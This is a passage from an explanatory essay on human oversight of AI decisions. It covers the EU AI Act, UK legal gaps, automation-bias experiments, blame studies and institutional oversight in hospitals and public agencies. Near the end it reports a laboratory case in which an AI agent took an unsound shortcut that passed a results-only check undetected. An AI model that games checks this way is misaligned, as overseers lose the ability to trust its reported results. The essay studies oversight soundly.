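Article 26 prohibits police from using only a facial recognition match from recorded footage to make a decision that legally harms someone. This would have ruled out the Detroit arrest, but, as with other bans on "solely" automated decisions, a detective could get around it by adding a token check. Under Article 14's stronger safeguard, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the Act lets national or EU law exempt the police from this check where the law considers it disproportionate. Laux also notes that two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgement, and he would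 add a third if accuracy is the aim.

Green criticised the original proposal for containing so few red lines, and the law has since moved closer to his position. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, some predictions of individual crime and, with exceptions, real-time facial recognition by police in public places.

The Act also creates several oversight institutions, which *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes. The AI Office in the European Commission helps enforce the rules, and the 2026 amendments expanded that role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An AI Board brings together the member states, an Advisory Forum gives advice, and a Scientific Panel can alert the Commission to dangerous general-purpose models. Each country also has authorities that supervise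 the market and the organisations that assess AI products. These bodies can put pressure on a developer or a careless deployer, but none of them decides whether a particular department may use a particular technology, as Cambridge's council does.

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
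|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and access to public services |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Garrigues, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards developers need. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Public authorities may have even longer for older systems, since *Entry into force, application dates and transitional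 provisions* gives a final compliance date of 2 August 2030. A European city that already uses a benefits system could therefore run it for years before these duties apply.

### Gaps in British law

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Drawing on ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the law as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms that AI causes, but no body coordinates their work. People can therefore be harmed in the gaps between regulators and have no way to get redress. They may not even know that an organisation used AI.

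The joint parliamentary committee lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. It also found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. Green saw agency leaders pass blame to their staff, so the two findings together suggest that developers can pass blame to agencies, which can then pass it to caseworkers. An oversight body inside the benefits office could stop only the office's leaders from shifting blame to staff. To stop the developer from shifting liability to the office, the city would need a better contract or a change in the law.

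The committee calls for an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions. It wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it. The evidence is fairly convincing that people fall through gaps in the present system, but it can't establish that a new regulator would close them. Someone harmed by a benefits decision might still have to deal with the new regulator, the data protection authority, an ombudsman and a court.

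### Cost, delay, capture and participation

Institutional review is expensive, and some critics think Europe already has too much of it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus provided more time without solving the problem. Green's tests would add to those demands.

Such a trial may cost less than expected. Suppose caseworkers get 90% of test files right without the software, and the city wants to know whether the software raises this to 92%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that improvement would need about 3,200 decisions with the software and 3,200 without it. At eight minutes each, these 6,400 decisions would take about 850 hours. A city that reviews 20,000 cases a month at eight minutes each already spends about 2,700 hours on them. Experienced staff would also have to establish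 the right answer for each test file, which could easily cost more than the trial itself. But if the trial showed that the eight-minute reviews were useless, the city could stop paying for them.

A small town couldn't afford this alone, but several towns could share a trial. Each town would still have to monitor its own staff, because Green cites research suggesting that how people respond to an algorithm depends on local arrangements.

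The effect of delay depends on what is delayed. Green's proposal delays the algorithm until the public approves it, whereas under the AI Act the safeguards are delayed while organisations keep using their systems. Green's arrangement seems safer, but it harms people too, because a good system still under review can't help those whom tired or biased officials are wrongly refusing. Green replies, correctly, that an agency can reject an algorithm and still make other reforms, but those also take time.

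Frequent updates make the problem worse, because a council can't hold a public meeting every time a supplier changes its model. Novelli and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from medicine. A developer would describe in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Regulators would approve this plan when they first assess the system, and later changes within the plan could go ahead without a new assessment. Such a plan would not have prevented the hostel refusals unless it had covered the other firm's address records.

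Reviewers may also come to serve the interests of the organisations they review. Laux worries that auditors who depend on a few large technology companies for repeat work will avoid upsetting them. Rotation and published results should help. He also suggests competition between oversight providers, citing Airbus and Boeing, which developed rival approaches to aircraft automation. But those companies were competing to build better aircraft, whereas auditors chosen by the developers they review may compete to be lenient. Rotation would work better if a public authority assigned the auditors and the developers paid a fixed fee.

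Capture can happen inside a public agency too. Under Green's proposal, the agency writes the case for a system its leaders already want, perhaps with the supplier's help. An independent reviewer should therefore have access to the raw test results, including those from trials the agency left out of its report.

Public participation is probably the weakest part of Green's proposal, and he concedes that doing it well remains an open challenge. Benefit applicants have little time to read a technical report or attend a council meeting, while suppliers can pay people to do both. Even organised groups often fail to change policy. Before the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked it to set red lines for AI uses. According to Green, the proposal permitted most of the uses they had highlighted and merely classified them as high-risk.

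Green could answer that this is why the public, or a body it elects, needs the power to refuse, not just a chance to comment. A council could also pay a welfare charity to examine the report on behalf of applicants. But an elected council represents the majority, and most voters don't claim housing benefit. They might approve a system that saves money by wrongly refusing a few people.

A public vote could then make a bad system look legitimate, which is also Green's objection to human oversight. The benefits office could tell a family in a hostel that the council had approved the software after a full public debate. Laux's fifth principle is a useful addition because it lets people who lose the vote, or never had one, appeal or go to court.

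## Experiments on overseers and on blame

Green proposes barring agencies from relying on human overseers until tests show that these overseers catch mistakes. Psychologists have run tests of this kind since the early 1990s, when airlines were installing cockpit computers that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions.

### Pilots, gauges and a fallible aid

In a 1992 experiment, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots an automated checklist that instructed them to shut down the wrong engine. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

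Mosier then worked with the psychologist Linda Skitka to find out why. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes five further studies. In the first, 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

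The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the map or gauges contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid prevented many ordinary slips and introduced a smaller number of errors that people rarely made on their own. A city could easily get the same result from a benefits system. Average accuracy would rise, but the system would make new errors about a few people, such as hostel residents, whom caseworkers used to treat correctly.

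People may follow a computer's wrong instruction because they don't look at the other evidence, or because they look and trust the computer more. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine had failed, and told them how reliable each source was. The students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably not looked at the other evidence. If so, printing the address record next to the benefits system's recommendation should help, though a caseworker with sixty files has less time to think than the students did.

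### Training, a second person and accountability

In the second study, 144 students worked either alone or in two-person crews. Some heard only that they could check the aid's instructions, some heard that they must, and some learned about the two typical errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Only the lesson about typical errors helped students resist wrong instructions. Those who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. Nothing Skitka tried, including the lesson, helped with events that the aid failed to announce.

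This gives some support to the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias, since awareness reduced one kind of error by about a third. But the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. An oversight body should also expect training to help more when a system makes a bad recommendation than when it misses a problem. A caseworker can learn to question a high risk score, but nothing prompts her to open a file that the system wrongly failed to flag.

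Crews did no better than individuals on either kind of error, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The study therefore tested the effect of seating a busy colleague beside the pilot. The AI Act instead requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, which might work better.

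Making people accountable has reduced errors in some experiments but not in others. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. But in an experiment the same group published in 2000, students made fewer errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students held accountable.

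Professional pilots probably feel accountable already, so it adds little when an experimenter tells them they are. The same may be true of the head of an oversight body. Her signature obliges her to explain the system's errors, but it may not make her better at noticing them.

### Professionals and current AI systems

Students and online volunteers have little reason to check anything carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing realistic tasks, while many of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

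Expertise is not complete protection, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
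|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are large effects in people doing their own job. The conditions were unusual, since users would soon stop trusting a product that failed on 30% of cases. Each error from a better product might have a stronger effect, because radiologists would have even less reason to expect it.

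Newer trials use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

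Some of that difference may not be automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice, so a physician who ignored every wrong recommendation could still have scored lower than a colleague who was shown the right answer. A third group without AI would have shown how much harm the bad advice did. The trial also can't show whether training works, because all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

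In a later trial of a remedy, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light signal with a numerical rating. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

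The result is encouraging, and the method is cheap enough for a benefits office to copy. But the test probably made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers had planted the errors in one model's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same errors. In practice, models are often trained on similar data and may make the same mistake, in which case the light would be green when it should be red.

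### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The largest of these experiments comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

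About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI model that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" model that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told those who received advice which model it came from, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

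The warning made little difference, because the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and against Italians.

The model influenced the professionals only weakly, but that was enough to change who got the jobs and loans. According to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the same experiment, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the model's output showed a clear difference between applicants. Most would have earned more by following the model every time. The paper describes this as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, and finds that people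 overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

The payment scheme, which rewarded good predictions but not fairness, may have contributed. The generic model was the more accurate of the two, so following it was not irrational. Many employers create similar incentives, though. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals and found that the interviewees put their company's interests before their own views of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

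People deferred much more in a University of Washington experiment, where participants chose three of five candidates to interview. They followed the AI's biased recommendations 90% of the time (Norton, 2026, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*). HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* explains that the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so a participant who suspected no bias had little reason to reject the AI's choice. Bias fell by 13%, a fairly small improvement, when participants first took a test intended to reveal unconscious bias. Together, the two experiments suggest that how often people follow advice depends heavily on the task, so a city can't assume its caseworkers will follow advice at the rate found in someone else's study.

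### Whether groups do better

An oversight body is a group, and people often expect a group to catch what one person misses. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested this with 326 online participants. The participants read profiles of real defendants, saw predictions from COMPAS, and judged whether each defendant would reoffend, either alone or in a chatroom group that had to agree on an answer.

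Groups were no more accurate than individuals, and they followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. In the chat logs, members used the AI's prediction as a starting point and let it break the tie when they disagreed, which may explain why they followed it more. Groups whose members had different styles of thinking relied on the AI less but were no more accurate.

Groups had some advantages. They were more confident when they overturned a wrong prediction, and their decisions were fairer by one measure, which compares accuracy across races. But they also gave the AI more of the credit when its advice was right, which is a little worrying because they are meant to take responsibility for the result.

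The participants were strangers without legal or technical training, so an expert committee might do better. But the tie-breaking problem could arise in any committee that sees a machine's answer before forming its own. An oversight body could have its members write down their judgements before they see the system's score or hear from one another. It could also agree on another way to settle ties.

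Independent second opinions also change behaviour, but not always for the better. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which participants saw an AI recommendation together with a second opinion. Participants followed wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI model. Letting participants choose when to ask a peer sometimes reduced their reliance on wrong advice without making them reject correct advice more often.

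Two AI models that agree can be especially persuasive. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams generally used the help well, abandoning a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. That figure rose above 10% when the AI systems gave the same wrong answer. If a team's own answer was wrong and one AI confirmed it, the team missed 64.5% of its chances to accept correct help. Teams that were good at answering questions were not necessarily good at using AI, so a city that staffs its oversight body with excellent housing lawyers should still test how they handle the system's advice.

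### Who gets the blame

When overseers fail to catch an error, others must decide whom to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from case histories of accidents. Other researchers have since tested how people assign blame by giving them short fictional cases, or vignettes, and varying the details.

In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge cases where a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made an error, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less. This looks like a crumple zone, but the human driver had made a real mistake and could have prevented the death. A stricter test would reduce the driver's control step by step and measure whether blame fell too.

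People can also blame the software. In a 2021 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, people blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same bail decisions, but assigned the humans more of the duties that come with the task. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite a study by Noh in which lay people routinely treated AI as a moral agent while denying that it was conscious. If the public is content to blame the benefits software, the officials who bought it will face fewer questions.

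No published experiment seems to vary whether a committee or regulator was involved, which is the comparison that matters most for oversight bodies. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Participants could read one of three versions of the case of the wrongly refused benefit, in which the city has no oversight body, has one that approved the system, or has one whose warning it ignored. They would then rate how much blame the caseworker, the manager, the software company and any oversight body deserve. The body's approval might reduce the blame placed on the caseworker. It might instead protect the manager, who could say that independent experts had cleared the system, while the caseworker is blamed as much as before.

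Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only people's opinions about who is responsible, which can be wrong. Suppose the hostel's name was in the address record, and three caseworkers each clicked "accept" on a wrong refusal. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias, which helps to separate the three caseworkers.

| What happened | Type of error | Who seems responsible |
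|---|---|---|
| She had time to open the address record but didn't | Weak automation bias | The caseworker, for negligence |
| She read the record and trusted the score anyway | Strong automation bias | The caseworker, for giving up her own judgement |
| She had no time to open the record | Not automation bias | Mainly whoever set her workload |

The log would contain the same click in all three cases. People who hear about the refusal afterwards know it was wrong and may assume the caseworker had more influence over it than she did. Even if nine in ten of them blamed the third caseworker, she would still have had no time to open the record.

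Vignette surveys have some bearing on the philosophy because Da Silva's definition of a responsibility gap depends partly on robust intuitions, and surveys can test how robust those are. They might show that people want someone to answer for the refusal even after learning that everyone acted carefully. That would be evidence that people perceive a gap, but it would not identify who should fill it.

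### Reviewing a system instead of a case

The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment could not have seen the discrimination by looking at one pair of applicants, because choosing a man over a woman is often reasonable. The researchers found it only by comparing thousands of choices. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend moving from individual overseers to an integrated system that monitors outcomes, reviews overrides and gives decision-makers feedback about their own biases. They did not test such a system, but their recommendation is a reasonable inference from the failure of individual review.

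An oversight body could learn, as a caseworker can't, whether overrides at the benefits office correct more errors than they add. Suppose the system decides 20,000 cases a month and gets 1% wrong, or 200. Caseworkers catch 40% of these, which corrects 80 and leaves 120. But they also wrongly overrule 2% of the 19,800 correct recommendations, which adds 396 errors. The office then makes 516 wrong decisions a month, more than twice as many as the software would have made alone.

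In this example, review reduces the number of errors only if caseworkers overrule fewer than 80 of the 19,800 correct recommendations, or about 0.4%. The limit gets stricter as the software improves. If the software got only 0.1% of cases wrong, caseworkers would correct just eight errors a month, and they would have to overrule fewer than about one in 2,500 correct recommendations. A city that counted only the 80 corrections would miss the errors its caseworkers introduced and think they were doing well. Counting errors is a crude measure, though, because wrongly refusing a family does more harm than wrongly paying one, and some applicants may value having a person look at their file.

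The body can measure both rates. To estimate how many errors caseworkers catch, it could slip 100 files with known faults into their normal work and intercept the decisions before any letters went out. If they caught 40, the true rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. Experienced staff could find the wrong overrides by rechecking every file on which a caseworker disagreed with the system, 476 a month in this example. The body could then use the results to decide whether to train the caseworkers, give them more time, restrict overrides to certain kinds of case or stop using the system.

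People who review systems have some advantages over people who review cases, because they can wait for more data, compare groups of applicants and question the software company. But the experiments tested people who judged individual cases or monitored instruments, so they don't show that system reviewers make fewer errors. System reviewers may rely on automated summaries, and a monthly report with no warnings resembles the situation in Skitka's simulator when the automated aid gave no alert. Neither training nor a second person helped in that situation. The city's auditors could test the oversight body in the same way as the caseworkers, by planting a known fault in the data behind a monthly report and checking whether any member asks about it.

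## Interviews and fieldwork inside organisations

Researchers have studied who finds time to sit on an oversight body, and what happens when the body objects to something, by interviewing people who oversee AI at work and, less often, by spending time with them. Planting a known fault in a monthly report would show whether the body notices it, but would not answer these questions.

### Hospital committees

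Some hospitals already have committees that review AI tools. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people in Britain and the United States between March 2024 and March 2025. They chose radiology because it has adopted AI more widely than other medical specialties. Eight interviewees were radiologists, eight were medical physicists or similar scientific staff, and the rest came from research, industry and regulation. Most interviewees had helped govern AI in a hospital or a professional society.

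The interviewees came from 15 institutions, which governed AI in very different ways. British hospitals varied too, even though the National Health Service (NHS) is fairly centralised. The government had paid for stroke-detection software across the NHS in England, but each hospital had to manage it with whatever staff and money it had. A medical physicist at an American academic hospital said the hospital was still writing its policy. An American radiologist said a department adds tools one at a time, until it realises that it has five and isn't really tracking the quality of any of them.

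The committees also had different powers. One American committee rarely rejected a tool. Instead, it asked clinicians to document or justify their request better, partly because people might go around a committee that said no too forcefully. Committees elsewhere acted as gatekeepers, and a tool might have to pass several rounds of checks before clinicians could use it.

The worry about evasion seems reasonable. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in the summer of 2025 about AI in British central and local government. Some said that council staff secretly put sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, although national guidance barred civil servants from doing this. One spoke of well over a thousand users a month. An oversight body that reviews only purchases would miss the use of a free website, so it also needs to ask staff what they use and offer them a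 safe alternative.

Many hospital committees began because a few clinicians wanted them. Ganesh and colleagues call these people "governance entrepreneurs". Some had the work in their job descriptions, but many did it unpaid, and some hospitals relied on medical students and junior doctors. A few British interviewees applied for short-term grants to fund it. Medical physicists also hoped that a committee would give them more influence, since hospitals sometimes introduced AI without consulting them, even though the physicists were responsible for quality assurance.

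Volunteers probably care more about the work than people assigned to it, but they can leave at any time, and nobody can require monthly reports from them. Monitoring after a tool's launch seems to suffer most. A British interviewee said that initial approval took so much work that later checks became an afterthought, whereas a hospital would routinely audit and appraise a staff member doing the same job.

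Testing a tool before buying it was also difficult. Performance can differ between groups of patients, so a tool that satisfied a regulator may do badly at a particular hospital. One British scientist met a radiologist who had installed several tools believing that a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, guaranteed that they would work there. Some hospitals run new software in the background, in "shadow mode", while staff measure its performance. But several interviewees said manufacturers were reluctant to offer trials, and a British radiologist complained that procurement rules let staff score a supplier's evidence but not test the tool on their own data.

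Nearly all the interviewees thought the clinician who used a tool had final responsibility for what happened to the patient. They gave legal and professional reasons, and some noted that vendors wouldn't accept responsibility. One scientist thought nobody should be responsible if everyone had done their best in good faith. That may be right about blame, but on Kiener's view the patient would still deserve an explanation.

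Interviewees disagreed about who should check that a tool kept working, suggesting individual departments, a central hospital group, the NHS and an independent body. One thought there was little point in planning the checks until someone settled whose job they were. Another's hospital lacked the resources for checks and trusted vendors to report on their own products. A radiologist could therefore have to answer for an error by a tool that nobody had checked since it arrived, and Ganesh and colleagues see a risk of moral crumple zones here. Their interviews can't show how often this happens, because they recorded clinicians' opinions about responsibility, not hospital or court decisions after an error.

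A British radiologist had heard a story second-hand that shows a simpler problem, which a committee could fix. An AI tool reported bleeding in a patient's brain, but a radiologist found none. The treating physician could see the AI's result and insisted that the radiologist call a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night to confirm there was no bleeding. The hospital could have decided beforehand who would see the tool's output and what to do when it differed from a radiologist's reading.

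All but one of the American interviewees worked at academic medical centres, which tend to have more money and expertise than other hospitals, so conditions elsewhere may be worse. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, research ethics committees in Tanzania describe similar trouble with workload, expertise and monitoring after approval, so the problem isn't limited to radiology or rich countries.

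### Oversight by professional teams

Hospitals also had ways of overseeing people's decisions long before they bought AI. In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) describe those used by the NHS in England and Wales, drawing on published literature instead of fieldwork. They use the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's idea of "rules in use", the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job and may never write down.

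A senior doctor checks a junior's recommendation by asking what else could be wrong with the patient and which test result would change the junior's mind. The answers show whether the junior has thought about the case. Every admitted patient has a named consultant who is responsible for them, though colleagues from other specialities may still be liable for their own part of a joint decision. A risk score is hard to fit into this arrangement because the consultant can't question it in the same way and its developer isn't present.

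Professional teams have weaknesses too. Juniors may hesitate to challenge a consultant, and data specialists may have even less standing. Morgan and colleagues cite an NHS report which found that digital professionals were on the same pay scales as administrative or clerical staff, and that few held senior posts. A hospital could give such a person a seat on its oversight body and still ignore them. Automation may also weaken oversight over time, because if software takes over the routine work that junior doctors learn from, fewer of them will become consultants who can tell when the software is wrong.

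The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers, which helps to explain why the hospitals argued about monitoring. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a report on one patient, a system designer looks for declining performance across many scans, and a compliance officer can order a model's retraining after reading patients' reports. The hospitals in the interview study had plenty of people to correct individual reports, but disagreed about who should do the other layers of oversight.

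### Public agencies and AI agents

A radiologist can check each result from a tool that reads one scan at a time. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that findings about chatbots, where a person can review every answer, do not carry over to agents, which act without anyone reviewing each step.

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether public agencies are ready for agentic AI. They reviewed the literature and interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency.

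In these agencies, separate units or individual officers handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when a project started, used a new kind of data or moved from prototype to wider use. Oversight mostly stopped after approval. Staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, so they saw any extra checking as a burden.

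Interviewees often described the relationship between project and compliance teams as adversarial. Some teams cut back projects before the compliance unit saw them, which they called "self-censorship". Schmitz and colleagues treat this as a problem, and it may be one if teams drop useful features out of fear. But if teams drop unlawful features because they expect a veto, the veto is serving its purpose. It is unclear from the interviews which was more common.

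These arrangements would work less well with an agent. Suppose the benefits office introduces an agent that emails landlords, updates address records and schedules payments. The data protection officer approves it in March. By June it is working across the housing, tax and payments departments and matching tenants to addresses in a new way. No one has started a project or added a feature, so nothing prompts a review. If the office instead required approval for every unusual action, the compliance unit would have no time for its other work.

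Schmitz and colleagues propose spreading oversight through the organisation and coordinating it centrally. Departments that use an agent would monitor it day to day, because they know what a correct result looks like. Specialist units would still do some testing before launch and occasional audits. Teams drawn from several departments would decide who is responsible for work that those departments share. Some interviewees already had steering teams that brought compliance experts into a project's management, and they reported that projects ran more smoothly.

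The researchers also want the tools to fit this division of work. Technical staff and subject experts would have separate displays, and civil servants would help design the controls they use. Older systems may record only part of a process, so a person would need to be able to take over when the agent's log has gaps.

The proposal's weakness is that it gives more work to departments that already say they have too much. A city would have to give caseworkers fewer files before asking them to supervise an agent. The agent's output would also influence the judgement of the staff supervising it, which is why Schmitz and colleagues want to keep some central oversight.

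The evidence is thin. All six officials had taken an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, and they described oversight of existing digital projects, so the conclusions about AI agents are inferences. Only one official named an AI-specific governance body with formal authority, but this is weak evidence that such bodies are rare. If half of all agencies had one, even a random sample of six officials would include at most one who named such a body about 11% of the time. The study is more useful for its account of how one-off approvals work, which doesn't depend on how many agencies use them.

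### Same measure, different result

Schmitz and colleagues recommend structures that worked for some of their interviewees, but a measure that works in one agency can fail in another. Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, tried to explain why by reviewing 21 published studies, nine of them from Scandinavia. Using a method called realist synthesis, they recorded each measure's setting, the response it provoked and the outcome, then looked for patterns across the studies.

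The study found 75 measures, including audits, training, ethics boards, citizen panels and explanation tools. The intended outcomes included 26 improvements in transparency and 14 in accountability, while the unintended ones included 28 accountability failures. One measure can appear in several counts, and researchers may prefer to study failures, so these counts aren't success rates. They do suggest that making a system transparent is easier than holding anyone accountable for it.

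Audits supported accountability where regulation was strong and staff had the skills to respond. In a fragmented organisation, an audit gave outsiders more information but did not secure accountability. Training helped staff interpret AI outputs in some agencies, but in others it made them rely on the system more and oversee it less. In Finland, the ethics board for AuroraAI, a government programme, brought different disciplines together and supported the use of anonymised data. But the board started late, which limited its influence, and boards elsewhere often lacked the authority to put their advice into practice.

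Gagua and colleagues explain these differences with three patterns. The most important for an oversight body is probably embeddedness, or whether a measure becomes part of ordinary work. Two cities could set up identical bodies and send the same warning about eight-minute reviews. In the first, the warning goes to the manager who sets the daily target, and she must reply before the next budget. In the second, it goes into a shared folder. The warning is likely to lead to changes only in the first city.

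Another pattern was that developers often decided what an audit would cover, while people with local knowledge had little say. In one case, an organisation moved a financial model into healthcare without adapting it. The last pattern was that explanations that staff couldn't interpret tended to make them trust the system more instead of questioning it.

These patterns are plausible, but Gagua and colleagues had to infer many of the mechanisms because the original studies rarely named them. Another team might read the same 21 studies and emphasise money or political pressure. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) does find something similar outside government. It compares four AI organisations with ethics initiatives and public commitments, and concludes that competitive pressure left their ethics reviews with little power over major decisions.

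### A laboratory that tests agents

Interviewees may not notice how they oversee a system, so it helps to watch them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists give AI agents ordinary research tasks and judge whether the results are scientifically acceptable.

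Passi and Singh describe three oversight practices: steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing it afterwards. To be effective, an overseer needs to know what the system can do, observe its actions, and be able to control its behaviour and intervene in time. Companies tend to provide a way to intervene first, because a pause button is easier to build than a useful account of what the agent has done.

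In the clearest example of auditing, an AI agent had to compare the speeds of fruit flies that researchers had filmed with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

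This is a problem for any oversight body that samples decisions and compares them with the right answers. A benefits agent might apply the decision for one flat to every flat in the building. The sample would show no errors as long as the tenants had similar incomes, and the errors would begin when a tenant with a different income moved in. The body would have to check some of the agent's steps as well as its results.

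Checking the steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite another study in which a system of five agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read them.

A good shortcut is to look for an obvious sign that the work has gone wrong. In another task, the agent had to identify when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. A researcher whom the report calls Ryo first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase. But the graph can't reveal every error. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by a single video frame and still produce a convincing graph.

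The team also argued about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A supervisor worried that very detailed instructions might "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with brief ones, but the detailed ones cost more because they required more computing. An office that wants an agent to do useful work has less reason to worry about giving away the answer, though someone must still find time to write the instructions.

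Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents decide in advance what counts as an incident and who may halt an agent, remove its access or order it to repeat a task. They also recommend that contracts guarantee access to the relevant logs and that overseers have time for oversight during working hours. An oversight body could take charge of all of this.

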